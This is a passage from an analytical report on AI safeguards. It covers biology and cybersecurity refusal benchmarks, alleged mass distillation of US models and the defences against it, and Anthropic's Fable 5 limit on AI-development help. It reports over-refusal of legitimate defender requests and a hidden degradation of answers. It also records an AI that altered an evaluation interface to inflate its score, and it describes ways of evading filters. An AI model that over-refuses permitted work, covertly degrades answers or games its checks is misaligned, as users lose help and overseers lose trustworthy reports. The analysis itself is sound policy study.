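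Scores can also go out of date within weeks. On 2 July, Marshall and colleagues retested four models they had first tested in the spring. On the prompts that models should refuse, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%. Gemini's score rose because Google had begun blocking requests with a filter, and the model still answered almost all of the harmless prompts. This is good evidence that a well-targeted filter need not hinder ordinary questions, though BioTIER cannot show how the filter affected design work.

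A model could be strict overall and still answer dangerous prompts on a particular topic. One topic, which SecureBio keeps secret, accounted for more than 40% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. Widening a filter's safety margin on other topics would not close this gap.

Developers have begun to report BioTIER scores themselves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives the Beam model's refusal rate on the high-risk prompts as 64.6%, the second highest of the 13 models compared. So at most one of the other 12 can have refused as often as the leading Claude models did in the summer.

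### Defensive requests in security

The best data on security come from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that the students sent to AI models during the contest. Because the requests came from students defending these systems, the Scale AI researchers could be sure that every one was legitimate without having to invent any.

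The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The refusal rate was highest for system hardening (closing off ways into a computer), at 43.8%, compared with 34.3% for malware analysis and 18.9% for responding to an attack under way. The models refused no requests to analyse logs, a task that involves few attack-related terms.

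Campbell and colleagues counted refusals with software that searches for typical phrases, and they included vague answers and advice to consult a professional. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a company post about the study, Campbell (2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and says the rate would be higher with vague answers included. But the paper's figure already includes them, so the share of students who got no help at all was probably below 12.2%.

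Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. This does not prove that the words caused the refusals, because people who write "exploit" are often asking for more sensitive work. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals, a list of attack terms and claims of permission did little better than guessing, while a numerical representation of each request's overall meaning did well. The models were apparently reacting to how much a request resembled an attack, not just to single words, and defenders' requests resemble attacks by their nature.

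Students who said they had permission were refused more often. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. When a request contained both a claim of permission and an attack term, the refusal rate was 50%. False claims of permission are a common trick, so there is some reason to distrust them. When the researchers reworded refused requests to leave out the claim, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Resending the same requests might have produced some of that drop, because models do not always give the same answer twice. Still, the result supports checking permission outside the conversation, as verified access does.

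All three models date from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often current models refuse. The newer GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses far less than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests, but The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reported that it did worse than Sol at finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributed the worse results to shorter and less detailed reports.

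Security also lacks an agreed list of requests that a model should refuse, so nobody can calculate a J for it without first choosing a policy. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes making that choice by rating the technical content of a request on five points: how much it contributes to an attack, how much harm the attack could do, how difficult the work is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users need it. Defenders would not have to prove their intentions, and developers would have to state how much defensive benefit they are giving up. The ratings would not settle the hardest cases, such as a working exploit, which can score high on both harm and benefit.

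### Research lost and harm prevented

None of these tests measured how much the refusals set back research. Someone who rewords a question and gets an answer loses a few seconds, but a refusal can also end an overnight automated job. Weidener and colleagues point out that one refused step stops a whole protein-design pipeline. If a pipeline had ten steps, each with an independent 5% chance of refusal, it would fail about 40% of the time. Refusal rates would also miss users who get a poorer answer from Opus through Fable's fallback, because they were not refused.

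Except for the students' requests, the prompts were also written for the tests. They came without the earlier conversation that might have made a filter more or less likely to block them. Most of the models have since been replaced, and none of the three biology papers covers Opus 5, which now receives Fable's blocked biology questions. The papers also can't be used to check the August cut in biology fallbacks that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.

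Developers have a more basic reply: harmless prompts can show how often a filter blocks legitimate requests but not how much misuse it prevents. In May, for example, Anthropic's filter blocked a grant application on a mosquito-borne virus. The application looked like civilian research, and a test might well have classed it as routine. The tests also include hazardous prompts, but these only partly answer the objection because attackers did not write them. Marshall and colleagues did not try jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English. A wide safety margin is meant to stop people who disguise their requests and keep trying, so these tests probably underestimate its benefit.

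The reply is correct, but it does not justify any particular filter. A filter that refuses more harmless work does not necessarily stop more attacks, and BioSecBench-Refusal found strict systems that missed many hidden hazards. Only developers can supply the missing evidence, because they hold the blocked requests. Outside experts could review a random sample of those requests under strict confidentiality and publish how many were dangerous, how many were legitimate, and how many they could not classify. They would also need a sample of requests that the filter let through, because the attacks it missed are not among the blocked requests.

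Even a confirmed block may prevent little harm if the user can turn to another model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts that BioTIER classifies as ones a model should refuse. BioTIER did not check whether the answers were correct, and a weaker model's mistakes may provide some protection. But this protection shrinks as permissive models improve, while a stricter model's refusals hinder researchers just as much as before.

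## Alleged mass distillation of US models and the measures against it

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of obtaining millions of Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts and using them to improve their own models. By late November, three US agencies and two committees of Congress had made similar accusations, some against other companies. Distillation is a standard technique that American developers also use. The dispute is about how much the copying helped Chinese developers, and whether it endangers anyone besides the companies whose models they copied.

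### How a student model learns from a teacher

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then picking one. Suppose after "She sat down on the", a large model gives "sofa" 60%, "couch" 30% and "bench" 10%. Ordinary training text contains only the word the writer used. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described a way to train a smaller model, the student, to match all the probabilities of the larger one, the teacher. From a single example, the student learns that "couch" was also a good choice and "bench" a possible one.

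The textbook method first softens both models' probabilities. If zᵢ is the score a model gives to word i, the softened probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 these are the model's ordinary probabilities. At T = 2 the teacher's figures in the example become about 47%, 33% and 19%, so the student pays more attention to the less likely words. With p for the teacher's softened probabilities and q for the student's, training adjusts the student to make this loss as small as possible:

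L = α · T² · Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) − (1 − α) · log s

The sum is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, and it grows as they diverge. In the last term, s is the student's ordinary probability for the word in the real text. The weight α balances imitating the teacher against fitting the text, and the factor T² keeps the imitation term from shrinking when T is large.

This method needs the teacher's internal scores, as dianawolftorres explains in the newsletter *Deep Learning With The Wolf*, but customers of a commercial model usually see only its text. They can still train a student on the teacher's answers as if a person had written them. The loss is then −Σₜ log q(yₜ), where q(yₜ) is the student's probability for the t-th word of the answer, given the question and the words before it. An answer contains "sofa" or "couch" but not the probability the teacher gave each word, so the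 student learns less from each example. But if the answer includes the teacher's reasoning, the student also learns how to reach the result.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller versions that cost less to run. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert describes most distillation as fairly benign, giving the example of using a strong model to clean up existing data and turn it into a small amount of high-quality training material. Distillation isn't illegal, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). But OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms are similar.

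### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together made more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In September it reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February, including one by Alibaba between May and July that was more than nine times as large as the first three combined.

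| Company | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | Abilities that the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and harmless-sounding replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Work by agents, programming, data analysis, and understanding images |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming by agents and use of software tools |
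| Alibaba | More than 151 million | Long tasks by agents, software engineering, and reasoning |

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way, and the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary customer behaviour.

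The September report also accuses DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of sending their users' conversations with the companies' own models to Claude, then training on Claude's replies. Some of these conversations contained names, email addresses and business data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot also used Claude to answer some customers who believed they were using its own model, Kimi. If these accusations are true, the companies wronged their own users, many of them in the United States and Europe, regardless of whether copying Claude was wrong.

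Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks in February, and that one attack on Google's Gemini involved 100,000 queries. According to Just Security, OpenAI described the same pattern to the House Select Committee on China and mentioned code that DeepSeek employees had written to access US models. On 23 April the White House made the same accusation in a memo to federal agencies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, blamed actors based mostly in China for "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns".

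The US government's fullest public account is a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, which the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure leaves out the value of the data DeepSeek took.

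Parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its models R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek kept updating both, but their dates would still be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for others to run and modify. These errors don't show that the main accusation is false, but they make the advisory unreliable on which model contributed what.

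On 20 November the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the findings of a seven-month inquiry by two House committees into American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees went further than the agencies, concluding among other things that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help to supply the data. In the foreword, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the chairmen write of "stolen intelligence". The committees had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor programming tool, about the models they use. They also received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and drew on the September advisory, so their report is not fully independent confirmation of what the agencies and developers had already alleged.

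### China's replies

PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander". Chinese officials took a softer line in private. AsiaOne describes a July meeting in Chengdu at which US Commerce Department officials warned that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where theft had occurred, but promised nothing specific.

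The companies have said less. Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked about papers in which its researchers describe training on the output of OpenAI's models, and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions about a delayed model. Their silence is weak evidence for or against the allegations, because a company facing possible US sanctions has good legal reasons to say little.

### How much the companies gained

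Outsiders have fairly good reason to believe that Chinese developers trained on American models' answers. Three competing American developers reported it in the same month, and Chinese researchers have described doing it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. They published this work openly, but it is not evidence that anyone used fraudulent accounts. The public has to rely on the accusers for that claim, and they have not released the records needed to check their attributions.

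It is much harder to say how much the copying helped. The agencies infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese development, but the amount of data collected is a poor measure of how much a model learned from it. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 300 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions used in a leading model's main training. A small set of well-chosen examples can still help a great deal, as the Shanghai researchers evidently expected theirs to. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation gave a significant boost with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected.

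Lambert thinks the benefit of distillation is very uneven. A laboratory with no training process of its own for some skill can gain a lot by copying a model that already has that skill, but it gains little in other areas. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers mass distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters noted that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

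A better test is what happens when Chinese labs can collect fewer answers from US models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Z.AI had missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The source is anonymous, and a team that misses a deadline may prefer to blame others. But the source knows the Chinese side, which has little reason to exaggerate how much it depended on American models. The statement suggests that the copying mattered to Z.AI, though perhaps not as much as Washington believes. In the same week, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said that a new design let it match models about three to four times its size.

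### What developers do to stop it

The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could produce. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as many near-identical requests targeting the same narrow skill. It shares technical clues with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. It has also tightened its checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups.

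Fable 5 handles suspected distillation like its other blocked requests, by openly falling back to Opus 4.8, according to the launch announcement quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. The US agencies instead advise developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. Secret changes are harder for a distiller to detect and work around. They are also much worse for an honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation, who may rely on the worsened answer. A notice would let that customer complain or choose another model.

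Most of Anthropic's recent measures protect Claude's reasoning, the notes the model writes before it answers. The company does not give customers the full notes in readable form. In October it published an experiment that supports this choice, reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the full notes therefore lowered the student model's score by 8.6 points on this test, but it does not prevent distillation, because the second model could still learn from Claude's answers and the summaries.

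Honest customers also lose something when they see only a summary of Claude's reasoning. A summary is often enough for a user who wants a rough idea of how Claude reached a conclusion, but a researcher who studies how models reason, or an engineer who wants to find exactly where a long calculation went wrong, would prefer the full original reasoning.

The newest measure is "preserved thinking". Programs that use Claude through its API receive its reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with each new message so that Claude can pick up where it left off. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the system now checks whether the earlier part of the conversation is unchanged. If it isn't, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning. Anthropic says distillers commonly abused the freedom to change earlier messages. The check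 began with API accounts created on or after 31 August. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, it applies to every API account.

Many harmless programs also change earlier messages. Some shorten a long conversation to save money, and others add reminders or give the model new tools halfway through a job. Their developers have to adapt them, and Anthropic warns that continuing without the earlier reasoning can considerably increase the number of tokens they pay for. Anthropic has released replacements for the most common techniques, some still in testing. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to do anything.

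Anthropic also runs a two-stage filter against attempts to extract reasoning and says that it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. Anthropic charges for blocked requests, which costs an honest user little but adds up for a distiller who makes thousands of failed attempts.

Such a filter has an advantage over one for detecting hackers because distillers send so much traffic. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Suppose the filter catches 90% of such a campaign and wrongly blocks 0.1% of 100 million honest requests (the 90% and the 100 million are invented). It then blocks 2.7 million distillation requests and 100,000 honest ones, so about 27 of every 28 blocks are correct. If the filter drove most distillers away and the rest sent only 30,000 requests a day, it would block 27,000 of those and still 100,000 honest ones. Nearly four in five blocks would be mistakes,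 even though the filter was just as accurate as before. Anthropic should therefore publish its error rate regularly instead of relying on one figure from a period of heavy attack.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvest by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens, not answers. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so a campaign it missed would make the result look better than it is. The delay at Z.AI provides some outside support for the claim that the defences work.

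One developer's defences help less if distillers can turn to a competitor's model, and Anthropic has urged other companies to take similar steps. Cooperation has been slow, partly because competitors who share warnings and agree on whom to block may fear breaking antitrust law. Just Security describes the weak joint response to distillation as a case study in how this fear deters useful collaboration. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, shares information among its members, but SpaceXAI and the smaller developers do not belong to it.

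### Safety, national advantage or commerce

Developers and officials give three reasons for stopping distillation, often without distinguishing between them. They say that copies may lack safeguards, that copying erodes America's lead over China, and that it takes away what a company has paid to develop. Each reason would justify different measures, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

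The worry about safeguards has a sound technical basis. A distilled model learns from another model's answers, and Anthropic's filters are separate from Claude, so training on Claude's answers can't copy them. The distilled model may not learn to refuse either, since distillers have no reason to collect refusals. Anthropic also reports that distilled models in its research became more capable in biology and hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either subject, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. That is plausible, and it would mean that a harmless question about geometry can contribute to a dangerous model. But this is Anthropic's own result, and outsiders would need the underlying scores to judge how large the effect is.

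The best public example is Zhipu, which Anthropic says distilled the hacking abilities of leading US models. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits without human help, at about the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. The committees add that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for security work to date, and that someone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. If distillation let Zhipu release the model even a few months earlier, defenders had less time to fix their software.

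Even so, most of the danger in this example comes from Zhipu's decision to let anyone download the model. An equally capable model trained without copying and released in the same way would create the same risk. Missing safeguards also don't indicate that a model is a copy. In the RefusalBench tests of protein-design requests, Llama 3.3, from the American company Meta, refused least. A distiller that kept the student model on its own computers, behind good filters, would do little damage to safety. American developers' terms forbid such copying too, which suggests that safety is not the ban's only purpose.

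The requests fit a commercial motive on both sides. The Chinese companies mostly wanted help with programming, tool use and long tasks, which are the abilities customers pay for. The copies could still be dangerous, since Mythos Preview's hacking skill grew out of its programming skill. But Anthropic says it has seen no attempt to distil the Mythos models, which only vetted users can access. Except in one campaign involving Fable 5, the distillers Anthropic reported were copying models it had judged fit for general sale with narrower safeguards.

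Anthropic can reply that it is giving up money to stop distillation. 许 reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic and called the lost revenue meaningful. At the full list price of Opus 4.8, each trillion tokens would bring in between $5 million and $25 million, depending on the mix of input and output. That is a real but modest sacrifice for a company that promised up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing. A business would also turn this traffic away if it expected to lose far more to a cheap competitor later. The lost revenue therefore shows that Anthropic takes distillation seriously, but not which of its reasons matters most.

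The delay at Z.AI most directly supports the argument about national advantage. American developers restricted access to their models' reasoning, and a Chinese rival apparently fell behind schedule. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the US government and American companies are cutting off methods on which Chinese developers had long relied. Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips, argues that people wrongly take fast Chinese progress as proof that the controls fail, when that progress depends in significant part on American models. That argument is strong if distillation contributed as much as Washington claims. But if distillation was only one factor among several, including Chinese developers' own engineering, stopping it would slow them less than Washington hopes.

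The evidence supports the commercial and national reasons for restricting distillation better than the safety reason. Safety is a good argument against copying models with advanced hacking or biological skills, especially when a company then publishes the copy. It is a much weaker reason to forbid all training on a model's answers, including training by a university or by a company that takes precautions. A government may reasonably want to preserve a lead over a rival state, but it should defend that aim separately from safety, since a lead for American companies does not by itself make anyone's model safer.

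### Bills and sanctions

The White House's April memo mainly promised to share information about distillation with American developers and help them coordinate, though ASIS International reports that the administration was also exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. On 23 July Senators Schiff and Banks introduced a bill to let US laboratories share more information with each other, according to the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). Of the measures before Congress, this one is the least likely to harm researchers, as long as the shared warnings don't become a common blacklist with no appeal. In October CyberScoop reported on another bill, which concerns NIST guidance. Such guidance is normally voluntary, so it would probably change less than sanctions would.

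The most far-reaching proposal is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which Representative Huizenga introduced on 15 April. According to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, the bill would create a legal framework, led by the Commerce Department, for identifying, naming and punishing foreign entities that take part in what it calls model extraction attacks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 after a session on 22 April. In July the Center for Data Innovation (2026), part of the think tank ITIF, called it a good vehicle but asked Congress to correct four shortcomings before advancing it.

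One of its objections is that the definition of extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on violations of terms of service. These private contracts differ between companies, change often and forbid much that poses little or no risk to security. A company could therefore widen the reach of a federal sanctions law by changing its own terms. Because the bill is aimed at foreigners, researchers abroad would be most exposed. A European university that trained a small medical model on a few thousand of Claude's answers, using its own name and paying for its own access, might breach a clause about competing products, and its lawyers could well advise against the project.

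Officials could also act without a new law by putting companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export controlled goods without a licence. In March, IAPS had recommended that the government consider this, along with penalties under a 2022 law on the theft of intellectual property. As of mid-October, no company had been listed over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The Commerce Department next acted on chips, and since 19 November it has used licence requirements to limit Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that losing such access completely could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more.

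Zhipu's case suggests that adding a company to the Entity List has limited effect on distillation. Zhipu was already on the list when, according to the agencies, it distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Listing makes it harder for a company to buy chips openly, but it does little to stop one that accesses models under a false name.

Congress could answer much of the Center for Data Innovation's objection by using Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation, which is narrower than the company's terms. Anthropic defines it as an industrial-scale, covert campaign to copy a model's abilities without permission, and says that fraud typically makes it possible. A law limited to distillation that is both large-scale and deceptive would cover the campaigns that Anthropic and the agencies describe, and would leave the European university to settle any breach of contract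 with Anthropic directly.

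## Fable 5's limits on help with building AI models

Anthropic's terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers or using Claude to do the engineering for such models. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic began to enforce the second ban by making Fable 5 worse at that engineering, without telling the affected users. A day later, it promised to make the limit visible but kept it in place. The limit can hinder academic researchers as well as rival companies.

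### A limit that users could not see

Anthropic announced the policy in a short passage of a 319-page system card. The policy covered "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. The examples were pipelines for pretraining (a model's first and largest round of training), systems that spread training over many computers, and AI chip design.

Fable 5's other filters openly pass a blocked request to an older model. When the limits on help with building AI models applied, Fable 5 kept answering, but less well. The programmer Simon Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) quoted the methods Anthropic had listed, which included changing the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and retraining a small set of its parameters.

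Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. For those organisations, the limit would not have been a rare event. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would affect 30% of their requests. The real share would probably be lower, because AI developers probably send far more traffic than average.

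Weakening a model in one narrow area is also technically difficult. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of distress in Mythos 5. It says the version it launched did not increase those signs of distress.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's first reason was the safety concern that Claude would help other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe this risk was. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes an Anthropic essay, published five days before the launch, about AI that speeds up its own development. In the most extreme of the essay's three scenarios, AI systems fully automate their own development and people may lose control of them. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but said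 it would not pause alone.

Fable 5 was well short of that scenario. Anthropic wrote that the underlying model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and had not doubled their pace of progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an early version on 38 of its hardest software tasks and thought the model probably could not reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic restricted help with building AI models even though it judged that the model had not crossed the company's danger threshold, as it did with help towards new types of biological weapon.

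One of Anthropic's tests gives a rough idea of how much help it was withholding. Models had to speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5 made the training about 70 times as fast on average, and Opus 4.8 about 33 times. But the older Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released to the public without this limit, made it about 51 times as fast. A rival could therefore have got much of the benefit from an older Claude model, at least on this task. Fable 5's advantage may be larger on the many other problems involved in training a frontier model.

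Anthropic's second reason was that its terms ban building competing models. It argued that a technical limit would affect the developers most willing to break those terms. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez, for *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026), that such bans were standard in the industry, and it added a third reason, national security. The US and its allies have better AI chips and better software for running them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries improve their chips.

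### The objections

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own profession, though he did not dispute Anthropic's right to restrict its product. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic had not given AI research a visible filter, as it had biology. He suspected that Anthropic was protecting its lead. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with its maker's goals.

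Andrew Ng, whose former team at Google published the design that today's language models are based on, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that the whole field, including Anthropic, had benefited from open research, and that Anthropic was now using safety to hinder potential competitors. He compared the rule to Microsoft forbidding customers from using its tools to write competing software.

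Some critics worried that the policy would hurt the cause of AI safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that safety had been hype to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work on AI for science at Anthropic, suggested that people using AI against cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. That was probably exaggerated, since the limit targeted the systems used to train large models, and most medical projects don't build such models.

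Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, proposed the reverse of Anthropic's policy. He argued that to slow down AI that improves itself, the leading company should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. This is a serious problem for the safety argument, because the leading company determines how fast the frontier advances. Anthropic says AI already gives its own work "a meaningful acceleration", so weakening the model only for others slows the companies behind Anthropic.

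Anthropic can answer that those companies may be less careful, and that a leader with rivals close behind has less time for safety work. This argument is coherent, but accepting it requires outsiders to trust Anthropic more than its competitors, and a company concerned only about its market position would want the same rule. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz defended the restriction as legitimate even if Anthropic's motives were partly competitive, and attacked only the secrecy.

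### The retreat to visible blocks

Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after launch. It said that blocked requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in security and biology, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune. Anthropic published a revised system card the next day.

Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that users can probe a visible filter, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden filter could be narrower, with very few false positives, and ready sooner. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change to a visible filter.

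The critics were only partly satisfied. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Lambert wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that he had expected a restriction eventually, and that the silent manipulation had damaged his trust more than losing access would have. Under his post, a reader complained that the filter had flagged a question about why so little research had followed an obscure 2012 paper on reinforcement learning. This is a single anecdote, but the question sounds far from frontier development, and Anthropic had said that a visible filter would make this kind of mistake more often.

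### What secrecy gains and what it costs

A hidden limit does have the advantage that evaders can't easily learn to avoid it if they can't tell when they have triggered it. As Mowshowitz explains, an evader learns something about what the filter reacts to from every visible block. The evader can then reword the request until it gets through, and the developer has to widen the filter to compensate, which catches more innocent people.

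This advantage is probably smallest against the rivals Anthropic cared about most. Anthropic had announced that the limit existed, so any competitor could look for it. A company able to train frontier models could give the same task to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, measure which model's program trained faster, and use that one. The hidden limit would have worked best on people who posed little danger, such as students with one graphics card, who can rarely run such a check.

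Secrecy harms research mainly because nobody can tell what an experiment has measured. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) shows how a visible block avoids this. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions on RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, and scored 0.36%. The API marked each refusal, so the researchers could explain that the score reflected the filter rather than the model's diagnostic ability. If the filter had secretly weakened the answers, they would have had over a thousand ordinary-looking diagnoses and might have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at medicine.

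The problem would be worse in studies of AI development, where the hidden limit applied. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), researchers had Fable 5 further train a small open-weight model, with very uneven results. In the best run on a programming test, the small model scored 54.3%, versus 32.0% when Opus 4.6 trained it. In a run on mathematics, Fable 5 spent about 72% of its time investigating training speed and produced no reliable gain. Under the original policy, researchers who saw such a failure would have had to wonder whether the model was struggling or Anthropic was limiting it.

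A hidden limit also makes people suspicious about requests it doesn't affect. Mowshowitz argued that a visible block on 0.3% of requests does less damage than a hidden limit on 0.03% if the hidden limit makes people worry about 3% of their requests. These figures are only illustrative, but the early reaction supports his argument. Many people confidently claimed that the limit must affect far more requests than Anthropic estimated, and users had no way to check.

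Mowshowitz also offers the best argument in Anthropic's defence, that every AI company already inhibits some answers invisibly through training. However, training changes a model for everyone, so outsiders can measure the result. A limit that depends on the request can make answers worse in real work without changing the results of a standard test. The same objection applies to US agencies' advice in September that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

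### What Anthropic blocks now

Anthropic's help page describes the current restriction as narrow. The restricted areas it lists are distributed training systems, chip design, and kernels for "certain non-standard chips". Kernels are small programs that make a calculation run fast on a particular chip. Restricting kernels for these chips fits the national security reason, but Anthropic does not name the chips, and engineers at an American start-up or university may also work on unusual hardware. Blocked requests now go to Opus 5.

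In its developer documentation, Anthropic says it refuses some security and biology requests because they could cause harm. It says it refuses some AI development requests because its commercial terms restrict work on competing models, and doesn't mention safety. This suggests that the commercial reason is at least as important as the one Anthropic put first in June, although a line in technical documentation is not a full statement of policy. Anthropic also warns on the same page that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the filter.

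Much AI research is still possible with Fable. The study in which Fable 5 trained a small model covered six runs and recorded safety-relevant behaviour, including changes to the official evaluation interface that raised the reported score without improving the model. Outsiders can discover such behaviour only if they can use a leading model for AI research. They also have to check their logs, because part of a "Fable" result may come from Opus after a fallback.

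### Terms that forbid competing models

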